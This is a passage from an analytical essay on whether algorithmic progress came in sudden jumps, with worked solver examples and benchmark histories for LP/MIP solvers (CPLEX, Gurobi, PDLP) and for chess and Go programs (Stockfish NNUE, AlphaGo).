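A small example shows how these solvers work. A workshop earns 5 euros for each desk and 4 for each shelf. A desk takes 3 hours and 1 board, a shelf takes 2 hours and 2 boards, and the workshop has 12 hours and 6 boards. With x desks and y shelves, the problem is to

maximise 5x + 4y, subject to 3x + 2y ≤ 12, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

If the workshop could sell fractions of a desk, this would be a linear program. The possible plans fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), and at least one corner is always optimal. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one. Here it can go from (0, 0) to (4, 0), where the profit is 20, and then to (3, 1.5), where the profit is 21. It stops there because both neighbouring corners have lower profits.

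Large problems have too many corners to list, so a solver's speed depends heavily on how it chooses which corner to try next. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its later rival Gurobi, has published much of the evidence on solver progress. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, gives solution times for an airline model from the late 1980s that had 4,420 constraints and a reputation for being unsolvable. With CPLEX 3.0 on the same type of machine throughout, the ordinary simplex method took 27,765 seconds. The dual simplex method, which starts from a plan that is too good to be possible and repairs the violated constraints, took 2,440 seconds. A better rule for choosing each step cut that to 273 seconds, making it about 100 times faster than the ordinary method.

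Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the area. They add a penalty that grows near the edges, then gradually weaken it so the path ends at the optimum. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 paper made this approach practical. Each step requires solving a large system of linear equations, but a few dozen steps are often enough. On the airline model, CPLEX's barrier method took 1,400 seconds.

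The workshop can only make whole desks and shelves, so its problem is an integer program. Branch and bound first ignores this restriction and solves the linear program, which shows that no plan can earn more than 21. It then splits the problem into two cases. With at least 2 shelves, the best plan is 2 desks and 2 shelves, which earns 18. With at most 1 shelf, the best plan is 3⅓ desks and 1 shelf, which earns 20.67. Because that plan includes a fraction of a desk, the solver splits this case again. The best plan with at most 3 desks earns 19, and the best with at least 4 earns 20, from 4 desks and no shelves. Solving these five linear programs proves that 20 is the highest possible profit.

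A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Adding the workshop's two constraints together gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, it can't exceed 4. With the constraint x + y ≤ 4, the best corner of the linear program is (4, 0), so the solver finishes after two linear programs without branching. MIP solvers solve a new linear program after each branch or cut, so faster LP methods speed them up too. The dual simplex method can start from the previous answer because the new program is almost the same as the last one.

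### Bixby's tests of CPLEX and Gurobi

In late 2007, Bixby tested twelve releases of CPLEX on identical machines, using 1,892 real-world models and a limit of 30,000 seconds per run (*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, 2012). Hernandez and Brown discuss this time limit. For each pair of consecutive releases, Bixby calculated the geometric mean speedup on the models that at least one of the two could solve. He then multiplied these means to get a cumulative speedup.

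Gurobi 1.0, released in 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0, so Bixby used Gurobi to continue the series. The Gurobi figures below come from Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), which does not specify their test set or time limit.

| New release | Speedup over previous release |
|---|---|
| CPLEX 2.1 | 3.1 |
| CPLEX 3.0 (1994) | nearly 5.5 |
| CPLEX 4, 5 and 6 | about 1.9 on average (see below) |
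| CPLEX 6.5 (1998) | more than 10 |
| CPLEX 7.1, 8, 9, 10 and 11 | about 1.9 on average (see below) |
| **CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007)** | **29,530** |
| Gurobi 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Gurobi 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Gurobi 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Gurobi 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Gurobi 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Gurobi 6.5 | 1.4 |
| **Gurobi 1.0 (2009) to 6.5 (2015)** | **38.6** |

Bixby gives numbers for only three of the eleven CPLEX steps and shows the rest as bars in a chart. Dividing the total speedup by those three leaves a factor of about 170 for the other eight combined, or 1.9 each if they were equal. They were not equal, since version 6.0 was hardly faster than version 5.0. But if the median step was 1.9, a jump would have to be a factor of at least 1.9³, or about 7, and CPLEX 6.5 would be the only one. CPLEX 6.5 would still qualify unless the median were above about 2.15. None of the Gurobi releases comes close to being a jump.

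The measured speedup also depends on the test. Bixby put the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2x in *1000X MIP Tricks* (2012), 12.8x in his 2015 talk, and 9.3x in a 2017 talk with the same title. The programs had not changed, so the models or the test conditions probably had. Vendors choose these tests, and their advertised figures are even harder to compare. Gurobi claims a 91x speedup on MIP since version 1.1, while FICO claims "up to 5.7x" for its Xpress solver since 2020, which is a maximum rather than an average.

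### CPLEX 6.5 and the date of a jump

Bixby attributes the 1994 gain to the maturing of the dual simplex method, and the 1998 gain to about thirty years of published research that commercial solvers had hardly used. Until then, those solvers relied largely on branch-and-bound methods from the 1970s, and became faster only because machines and LP methods did. CPLEX's developers systematically added as many of the published ideas as they could to version 6.5.

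Bixby credits cutting planes with the largest speedup, a factor of 33.3, on 78 models that earlier versions could not solve and version 6.5 solved in under 1,000 seconds. Presolve, which simplifies the problem in advance, contributed a factor of 7.7, better choices of which variable to branch on contributed 2.7, and heuristics for finding good solutions early contributed only 1.1. Version 6.5 did especially well on these models, so the factors are larger than they would be for typical models.

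The jump could be dated in several ways. Ralph Gomory developed cutting-plane algorithms in the late 1950s, but for decades most researchers thought them useless for solving MIPs in practice, until Egon Balas and his colleagues revived them in the 1990s. Other kinds of cuts proved useful earlier. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg modified a commercial solver and used it to solve real problems that had seemed intractable, and in 1987 Van Roy and Wolsey did the same for a broader class of problems. MINTO, a research program from Georgia Tech released around 1991, was the first general-purpose solver to use cutting planes systematically. CPLEX 6.5 then made these methods available to ordinary customers through its default settings.

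Most of the gain reached users at once, in a 1998 release, but the ideas behind it had accumulated over about forty years. If the advance is dated by discovery, it might not count as a jump at all. Experiments in 1983 and 1987 had already shown large gains, though only on selected problems and with specially modified software. Release dates show when users benefited, but they are much weaker evidence of how suddenly researchers had the ideas. The 1998 release does show that a company can collect decades of other people's work in a single release if its competitors have neglected it. This bears on Grace's question about competition, because CPLEX gained its lead here by implementing existing ideas rather than by finding a new one.

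### Solvers of 2001 and 2020 on the same machine

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough recent comparison. It compares CPLEX, Xpress and, for LP only, MOSEK from around 2001 with the 2020 generation, which also included Gurobi and, for LP, COPT. For each problem, it uses the fastest solver of each generation, because the best solver varies greatly between problems. Both generations ran on the same modern processor.

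On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were about nine times faster for LP and 50 times faster for MIP. Koch and colleagues measured hardware progress separately by running CPLEX 7 on a Pentium III and on the modern processor, which was about 20 times faster. Together, better solvers and hardware made LP about 180 times faster and MIP about 1,000 times faster. If hardware improved at a steady rate over the twenty years, its speed doubled every 4.6 years, so the LP speedup from better solvers equaled about 15 years of hardware progress and the MIP speedup about 26.

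The factors of nine and 50 include some benefit from hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores while the old ones mostly used one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on MIPLIB, the public library that supplied the MIP problems, which may have inflated the measured speedup on those problems. However, the factor of 50 leaves out every problem that only the new solvers could solve, so it may understate the improvement.

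That omission is large, because none of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, even with a full day on the modern machine. The new solvers solved those 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Dividing one day by 104 seconds would give a speedup of 830, but Koch and colleagues consider this misleading because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. Counting unsolved problems as taking the full time limit would give a measured speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

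Much of the gain in MIP came from needing fewer branches. On a problem called bell5, the number of branches fell from 687,056 to 915, and the solving time fell from 411 seconds on the Pentium III to 0.03 seconds on the modern machine. Of the 339 MIP problems in the study, the old solvers solved two without branching, and the new ones solved 25.

Faster machines would have done much less to increase the number of problems the old solvers could solve. Of the MIP problems used to measure the speedup, the old solvers could solve 91 within two hours and 105 within 24 hours. Twelve times as much time therefore increased the number solved by about 15%, or 4% per doubling, which is at the low end of the range for planners. Koch and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which a new method first makes a problem solvable, then better methods and faster machines both reduce the solving time, and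 once the problem is easy, most further gains come from hardware.

### Why some published speedups are so much larger

A widely repeated figure for the MIP speedup between 1991 and 2015 is 780,000-fold. It appears to come from multiplying two rounded numbers in Bixby's series, 29,000 for CPLEX and 27 for Gurobi up to version 6.0. Bixby's own totals range from 475,000 in 2012 to more than 1.3 million in 2017, depending on the last release included and the test used. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010), in *MIPLIB 2010*, report a speedup of 55,000 from CPLEX 1.2 to 12.2. Mittelmann's figure of one trillion, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, presumably includes the effect of faster machines.

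Multiplying the speedups of successive releases can give a much larger figure than comparing the first release directly with the last. Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 with CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 MIP problems and found a 67.9-fold speedup, whereas multiplying Bixby's release-by-release speedups between the same two versions gives 29,530. Version 1.2 solved 15% of a similar set of problems within 30,000 seconds, and version 11.0 solved 67%.

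Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem, with a time limit of 30,000 seconds for each. Version 1 solves the easy problem in 300 seconds, and versions 2 and 3 solve it in 30. Only version 3 solves the hard problem within the limit, taking 300 seconds. The comparison of versions 1 and 2 leaves out the hard problem because neither solves it, so the speedup is 10. Between versions 2 and 3, the easy problem has no speedup and the hard one has a speedup of 100, using the time limit as version 2's time. The geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the speedups from the two steps gives 100, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives speedups of 10 and 100, with a geometric mean of about 32.

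If version 2 had also made the hard problem ten times faster, without getting it below the limit, the true average would be 100. If it had made no difference to that problem, the average would be closer to 32. Chaining assumes that solvers sped up as much on problems they could not yet solve within the limit as on the ones in the test, while the direct comparison ignores any speedup on the unsolved ones.

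The measured speedup depends on the choice of problems, even when versions from before and after the jump are compared directly. According to Koch and colleagues, Bixby and his co-authors compared CPLEX 5.0 with 8.0 on 758 problems and found an average speedup of about 12-fold. That is hardly more than the speedup for version 6.5 alone in the chained series. For problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours, the average speedup was 528-fold.

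The periods also differ. Koch and colleagues start with CPLEX 7.0, so they miss the 1998 jump and all earlier gains. If each CPLEX step without a figure gave a 1.9-fold speedup, the series had reached about 2,200 by version 7.1, which leaves a factor of about 350 for the later gains in the 780,000 total. That is close to the 335 that Koch and colleagues got with a 24-hour limit. The agreement is partly luck, since the problems and solvers differ, but it shows that speedups of 780,000 and 50 can describe the same history.

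### One production plan and a factor of 43,000

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology repeated an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. The 43,000 figure comes from this one problem, but writers often quote it as though it described linear programming in general.

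The 82-year figure comes from a single model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, which Bixby used in his talks. In November 2002 he started solving it with CPLEX 1.0, the 1988 version, on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and the run took 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, took 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than CPLEX 1.0. The 82 years is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower hardware.

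Across many models, Bixby estimates that LP methods improved by a factor of 3,300 between 1988 and 2004, while machines improved by a factor of 1,600. The production plan thus gained about 13 times as much from better methods as the average model. The plan's size probably explains part of the difference. From 1997 to 2001, the average speedup on 677 LP models was only 2.3, but it was more than 20 for models with over 500,000 constraints. Bixby also notes that the production plan's gain came with Dantzig's primal simplex method, so the speedup did not require replacing the oldest algorithm in the field.

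The average speedup of 3,300 times is generous, because Bixby counted the fastest of the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods for each model. A user who did not know which to choose would have needed to run all three. Bixby saw no significant improvement in LP algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a threefold speedup in the simplex method on large models by 2022.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

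The newest LP methods make good use of GPUs, which older methods could barely use. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used GPUs in 2020. GPUs are best at applying the same operation to large blocks of numbers, whereas simplex and interior-point codes spend much of their time solving irregular systems of equations in which nearly all coefficients are zero. These systems can also need a lot of memory. In 2009 an LP with 29 million variables took CPLEX 139 days, partly because the barrier method needed about 256 GB of memory, more than most machines had.

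PDLP, which researchers at Google introduced in 2021, avoids solving such systems. It is a first-order method, meaning that it only uses the slope of the objective and the constraints at the current point. It assigns a price to each limited resource and alternates between adjusting the plan and adjusting the prices:

x_new = max(0, x + τ(c − Aᵀp))

p_new = max(0, p + σ(A(2x_new − x) − b))

For the workshop, x contains the numbers of desks and shelves, p the prices of an hour and a board, and c the profits. A contains the hours and boards each product needs, b contains the amounts available, and τ and σ are the step sizes. If everything starts at zero and both step sizes are 0.2, the first step gives 1 desk and 0.8 of a shelf, and the second gives 2 desks and 1.6 shelves. Another step of the same size would use 13.8 hours and 7.8 boards, more than the workshop has, so both prices rise from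 zero to 0.36. The higher prices slow the growth of the plan. After many steps, the method settles at 3 desks and 1.5 shelves, with prices of 1.50 euros for an hour and 0.50 euros for a board.

Each step consists mainly of multiplying the table A by lists of numbers, which a GPU can do for many rows at once. But the method may need thousands of steps and approach the exact answer slowly. PDLP therefore rescales the problem, adapts the step sizes, and periodically restarts from an average of recent points. *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) compared PDLP with SCS, an earlier first-order solver, on 383 LPs from MIPLIB 2017. PDLP's geometric mean time was 6.3 times shorter, and this gain did not depend on a GPU.

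Lu and Yang (2023) moved PDLP to GPUs in *cuPDLP.jl* and reported performance comparable to Gurobi's simplex and interior-point codes on standard benchmarks. This comparison changes both the algorithm and the chip, so it doesn't separate their effects. On an ordinary processor, PDLP is usually slower than the best commercial codes except on very large problems, so most of the gain depends on using the algorithm and the GPU together.

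The 2025 successor, cuPDLPx, gives a cleaner measure of algorithmic progress because its predecessor also runs on GPUs. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) reports speedups of 2.5 to 5 on LPs from MIPLIB and 3 to 6.8 on Mittelmann's benchmark. These came from a new restart rule and a better way of balancing the adjustments to plan and prices. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 49% a year. At that rate, speedups of 2.5 to 6.8 equal about 2.3 to 4.8 years of hardware progress. The true equivalent is probably longer, because much of the recent progress in AI chips came from low-precision arithmetic, which helps little when an LP needs an accurate answer.

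Accuracy also complicates comparisons with simplex. First-order solvers stop when the remaining errors fall below a chosen tolerance, and a loose tolerance can make them look much faster. They also usually stop near the optimum rather than at a corner of the feasible region. A MIP solver needs a corner so that the dual simplex method can continue from it after each branch, and finding one takes an extra stage called crossover. Crossover is essentially a simplex computation and gains little from parallel hardware. A large speedup on one LP can therefore become much smaller when solving that LP is only the first step in solving an integer program.

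## How much of the progress in chess and Go came in jumps?

Chess programs have gained about 50 Elo points a year for most of their history. The clearest candidate for a jump on unchanged hardware is from 2020, when Stockfish, the leading free chess program, began to evaluate positions with a neural network. In 2015, AlphaGo surpassed the previous best Go program by more than four years' worth of ordinary progress. But it used far more computing than its rivals, both to play and to train, so the size of that jump depends on what counts as hardware.

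### How the programs search

A chess position allows about 35 moves on average, so looking ahead eight moves (four by each side) means considering 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with far fewer. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game even. If Black can answer White's next candidate move by winning a knight, the program can reject that candidate without looking at Black's other replies. If the program always examines the best move first, it needs only about 2 × 35⁴, or 3 million, positions. Each further level (one move by one side) then multiplies the number of positions by √35, or 5.9, which is close to the sixfold increase in speed per level that Grace quotes from Levy and Newborn's 1991 book.

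Later pruning rules save more work but can miss something. Null-move pruning lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if the position is still good, the program stops searching it. Late-move reductions search unpromising moves less deeply and return to one only if it does surprisingly well. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, shows the combined effect. To search 30 levels deep from the starting position, Stockfish 9 (2018) examined 208 million positions. Stockfish 17 (2024) examined 6.3 million, which means the count grew by an average factor of less than 1.7 per level. This 33-fold reduction between versions overstates the speedup, because newer versions consider fewer alternatives at each level.

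At the end of each line, the program has to judge the position. Until 2020 Stockfish did this with a formula that experts had written by hand. Its replacement, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. The input to the network is essentially a list of which piece stands on which square, and the first layer adds up a set of weights for each entry. A move changes only a few entries, so the program can correct the old sum instead of recalculating it. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, for example,

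new sum = old sum − weights for a knight on g1 + weights for a knight on f3

With this shortcut disabled, a 2023 version of Stockfish searched 0.70 million positions a second instead of 1.29 million and lost 68 Elo points.

Alpha-beta search worked poorly in Go, which has far more legal moves and in which nobody could write a reliable formula for judging positions. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it, called playouts. In its standard form, it next tries the move with the highest value of

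w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here w is the number of wins in the n playouts that began with the move, N is the total number of playouts, and c sets how much the program explores. If c is 1, a move with 60 wins in 100 playouts gets 0.82 and a move with 5 wins in 10 gets 1.19. The program tries the second move, because ten playouts are too few to dismiss it. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the search concentrates on the moves that win most often.

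DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this method. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the search could ignore most moves. It learned first from the games of strong human players. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a playout. AlphaGo Zero (2017) combined the two networks into one, dropped the playouts and learned entirely from games against itself. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi.

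### What is a doubling of speed worth?

An Elo lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. To convert a gain into a speedup, one needs to know how many points a program gains when it runs twice as fast:

speedup = 2^(Elo gain ÷ Elo points per doubling)

Chess programmers often assume about 60 points per doubling, which makes a gain of 100 points equal to a 3.2-fold speedup. At 120 points per doubling, the same gain would equal a 1.8-fold speedup, and at 30 points, a 10-fold speedup.

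rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, last updated in October 2021, measured the value for eleven programs by having each play against itself with twice the thinking time. The table gives the gain in Elo points for five of them.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draws, 8 against 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |
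| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 53% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |

Draws explain much of the decline. When 89% of the games are drawn, a program that wins all the others still leads by only 38 rating points. Stronger programs also find the right move sooner, so extra time changes their choice less often. A better evaluation reduces the value of speed further, because the network's evaluation already reflects some of what a deeper search would find. Stockfish 11, which still used the handwritten formula, gained about twice as much per doubling as Stockfish 14. In *Doubling of time control*, duncan quotes a forum user who extrapolated from another program's games that the gain would vanish at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800.

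The choice of openings also affects how many points a change in speed is worth. Many testers now start games from positions in which one side has an advantage, which produces fewer draws. The test without NNUE's shortcut used such openings, and Stockfish lost 76 points for each halving of speed, much more than Stockfish 14 gained from a doubling in balanced games.

A fixed conversion rate can therefore badly understate recent progress. In one-minute games from ordinary openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 points, which would equal a 2.3-fold speedup at 60 points per doubling. But *Useful data* reports a direct test in which Stockfish 14 was still slightly behind with eight times as much time, and the project estimates that it would need 16 times as much to match Stockfish 17. In ten-second games, it needed about six times as much. The two versions came out about three years apart,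 and single-core speed would have grown 1.8-fold in that time at 20% a year. At that rate, the sixfold speedup equals about 10 years of hardware progress and the 16-fold speedup about 15.

### Chess ratings before and after 2008

Grace found that the best chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades and attributed roughly half of this to hardware, though she called the estimates very noisy. The earliest ratings are little more than guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a 1957 program at about 800 points, from a source that doesn't explain its figure. It puts Rybka, the leading program of 2006, at 2,902, which makes the gain 43 points a year.

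Hardware may have contributed more than half of the gain before 2006. If machines doubled in speed every 18 months, a contribution of 25 points a year works out to about 38 points per doubling. The older programs in the table gained two or three times that from each doubling, although matches between copies of the same program tend to exaggerate the value of speed. At 60 points per doubling, hardware would account for 40 of the 50 points gained each year.

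The longest systematic record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no advance in this record between 1984 and 2018 worth ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest, in 2008, was worth about four years and would count as a jump under the threshold of three times the median step. But that year the association also switched to processors with twice the speed and four times as many cores, and from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points, and a new version of Rybka took the lead at the same time.

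Grace separated the two causes by looking at lists whose hardware had not changed. She found that Rybka's advance appeared there too, and that the jump on the Swedish list was larger by roughly the 120 points from the new machines. The two main lists are the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT). CCRL (2026) keeps conditions comparable by adjusting each tester's time limits to the speed of one reference processor.

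rebel13.nl's *Rating Lists* gives the best program of each year on both lists from 2006 to October 2021. On a single processor, the median annual gain was 38 points on CCRL and 52 on CEGT. Rybka 3 gained 87 and 107 points in 2008, two to three times the median, then stayed on top throughout 2009 with no further gain. None of the annual steps qualifies as a jump. The nearest miss was Rybka 3 on CCRL's multiprocessor list, with 106 points against a threshold of 111.

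Grace, writing in 2013, saw one large jump in 2008 and almost no progress since. But later figures show gains of 118 points on CCRL and 169 on CEGT between 2008 and 2013. The apparent standstill probably came from changes in how the lists calculated ratings, since all the top programs on CEGT had dropped by around 200 points at once in 2012. By 2011 Houdini had overtaken Rybka on both lists, and its author credited many of its ideas to open-source programs.

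From 2006 to 2021, ratings on the two lists rose by an average of 39 and 52 points a year on fixed hardware. Better methods alone thus raised ratings about as fast as better methods and machines together had in earlier decades. This comparison is loose because each list has its own scale. For example, CCRL rates Stockfish 18 at 4,103 on its list for Fischer random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, but that doesn't mean the program plays the variant better than ordinary chess.

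### Was neural evaluation a jump?

When NNUE arrived in Stockfish in August 2020, it beat the handwritten formula by 93 points on one processor core and by 89 on eight, according to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the program made this gain despite examining only half as many positions a second. Later that month, developers gained about 20 more points by using the network only in fairly balanced positions, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. Stockfish 12 followed in September, less than eight months after Stockfish 11, and was about 130 points stronger, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. At the 54 to 88 points per doubling that rebel13.nl measured for Stockfish 11, this lead equals a speedup of 2.8 to 5.3 times, or six to nine years of single-core progress at 20%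 a year.

*Useful data* also contains a tournament among nine releases, repeated with three sets of openings. The table shows how many points each release gained over the one before.

| Release | Unbalanced openings | Three-move openings | Eight-move openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 96 | 97 | 87 |
| Stockfish 9 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| Stockfish 10 | 57 | 64 | 56 |
| Stockfish 11 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
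| **Stockfish 12** | **174** | **217** | **174** |
| Stockfish 13 | 71 | 78 | 65 |
| Stockfish 14 | 77 | 75 | 67 |
| Stockfish 15 | 74 | 50 | 42 |
| Threshold for a jump | 218 | 209 | 181 |

Stockfish 12 made by far the largest gain in every column, but it passes the threshold only with the three-move openings. It narrowly misses with the eight-move openings and clearly misses with the unbalanced ones. It misses partly because later releases also made large gains, which raised the median. Those gains were large partly because NNUE left so much room for improvement.

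Over a longer period, Stockfish 12 stands out more. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates 15 releases from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 18 on one type of processor. Stockfish 12 gained 168 points in eight-second games, 105 in one-minute games and 90 in games of over two minutes, all above the threshold for a jump. In the longest games, the median gain is only 11 points, so three other releases also count as jumps, one with a gain of just 43 points. Several releases have lower ratings than their predecessors, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

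The two rating lists also disagree about 2020. The best program gained 125 points that year on CEGT, the largest annual gain on that list, but only 38 on CCRL, the median annual gain there. The lists use different formulas to turn results into ratings, and according to rebel13.nl, the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman has suggested that CCRL's formula counts draws twice.

The Stockfish project regularly tests its latest version against an older release in tens of thousands of games, under fixed time limits, on one core and on eight. These tests show that progress between releases can be uneven. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, a forum discussion, one user notes that the gain on one core had risen from 32 to 45 points since the previous test, and another replies that this followed nine months without real progress. This unevenness is hard to see in the total gain for each release. Stockfish's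 announcements give gains of 36 to 60 points for versions 6, 7, 11, 15 and 16, and the gains for versions 17, 18 and 19 are similar. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points ahead of its predecessor.

AlphaZero's debut in chess looked more dramatic than NNUE's but was a smaller step in Elo. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 with 28 wins and 72 draws, a 64% score, which implies a lead of 100 points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but ran on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, which Stockfish could not use. By January 2020, about two years later, ordinary improvement had more than made up that lead. Stockfish 11, still without a neural network, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost, according to its developers.

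### From one stone a year to AlphaGo

Go players measure a gap in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Progress was uneven in the Ing Challenge, which ran alongside a yearly computer tournament until 2000 and matched the winning program against strong young human players. The handicap at which the best program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and later stayed the same for three years. A gain of four stones in a year would be a jump, but the contest measured progress only in steps of two stones, so the actual gain may have been smaller.

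Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, but its effect is harder to see in the ratings than its importance suggests. Grace's records from an online Go server, where programs play humans, also show progress of about one stone a year from 2007 to 2012. For earlier years she had to rely mainly on Go programmers' estimates, because programs rarely played in human tournaments. One of those programmers, David Fotland, warned that these data were poor. Such a record could easily miss a sudden gain of two or three stones around 2006.

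Hardware mattered in Go about as much as in chess. Doubling the number of playouts added roughly 100 rating points in the middle of the range, and less at higher levels. But the choice of program also mattered a great deal. In a 2008 test, MoGo, then one of the best programs, played as well with 64 playouts as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024. If their playouts took equally long, MoGo's better search was equivalent to a 16-fold speedup.

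AlphaGo broke with this pattern. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. DeepMind's papers in *Nature* in 2016 and 2017 give ratings for AlphaGo and its strongest rival, Crazy Stone.

| Program | Playing hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 |
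| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo was a jump in Go progress. Running on one machine with eight GPUs, it was rated 961 Elo points above the Go program Crazy Stone. It still won 77% of their games when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones, so its lead was worth more than four years of earlier progress.

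About a quarter to two-thirds of that lead came from better methods, depending on which program's machine is changed to even out the hardware. If each GPU does the work of about 35 ordinary processors, which is the low end of Nvidia's 2017 estimate for an image-recognition network, AlphaGo's machine was about ten times as powerful as Crazy Stone's. Giving Crazy Stone enough processors to run ten times as fast would add about 340 points, at 100 per doubling, and AlphaGo would still lead by 620. When AlphaGo was instead cut to one GPU, it led by only 252 points, even though its machine was still more powerful. At 100 points per doubling, the part of the lead that came from better methods equals a speedup of between 6 and 75 times.

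The estimates differ because AlphaGo's networks depended on GPUs much more than Crazy Stone's playouts did. If a stone is worth about 100 points, the lower estimate amounts to two and a half years of progress, which is too little to count as a jump. The later versions are clearer evidence of one. AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many TPUs as the version that beat Lee Sedol and was 1,446 points stronger. Without any search, its network had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the version that needed 176 GPUs two years earlier.

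### Does training count as hardware?

All these comparisons leave out the computing used for training. For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about three weeks to train the policy network on human games, one day to improve it through self-play and one week to train the value network. That is about 1,450 GPU-days, or six months on the eight-GPU machine that played the games. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs just to generate AlphaZero's training games.

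There is a good case for counting training as part of the method. Giving Crazy Stone 1,450 GPU-days of computing in advance could not have made it much stronger, because it had no comparable way to store what it learned. AlphaGo's main innovation was turning computing done beforehand into better play, much as pattern databases turned a long calculation into a table for solving puzzles. On this view, AlphaGo Zero's progress on four TPUs is almost entirely algorithmic.

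But this kind of training became affordable only because chips had improved. If the price of computing halved every two years, the first AlphaGo's training would have cost 32 times as much in 2005. A program that trains for thousands of GPU-days before it plays has also used more computing than its rivals to reach its strength.

Dividing the training computation among the games played gives an answer between these two. At five seconds a move and about 125 moves per player, AlphaGo's eight GPUs use roughly 1.4 GPU-hours per game. Over 1,000 games, training adds about 35 GPU-hours to each, so the total is 26 times the computing used for play alone. If Crazy Stone also had 26 times as much computing, it would gain about 470 points at 100 per doubling, and AlphaGo's estimated lead would shrink from 620 to 150. Over a million games, training would add less than 3% to the computing per game, and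 the lead would hardly change. The neural jump in Go is therefore large for a program that many people use and much smaller for one built to win a few matches.

NNUE's first gain depends much less on this choice. The network ran on ordinary processors and learned from Stockfish's own evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, which took little computing compared with AlphaZero's training. Handwritten formulas also took computing to develop, since developers tuned them by playing huge numbers of test games. Later gains depend more on the choice. The network in Stockfish 14 learned partly from billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and the training of Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion. Part of Stockfish's recent progress on a single core therefore comes from computing that volunteers donated to another program.

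## How fast has the computing needed to train a neural network fallen?

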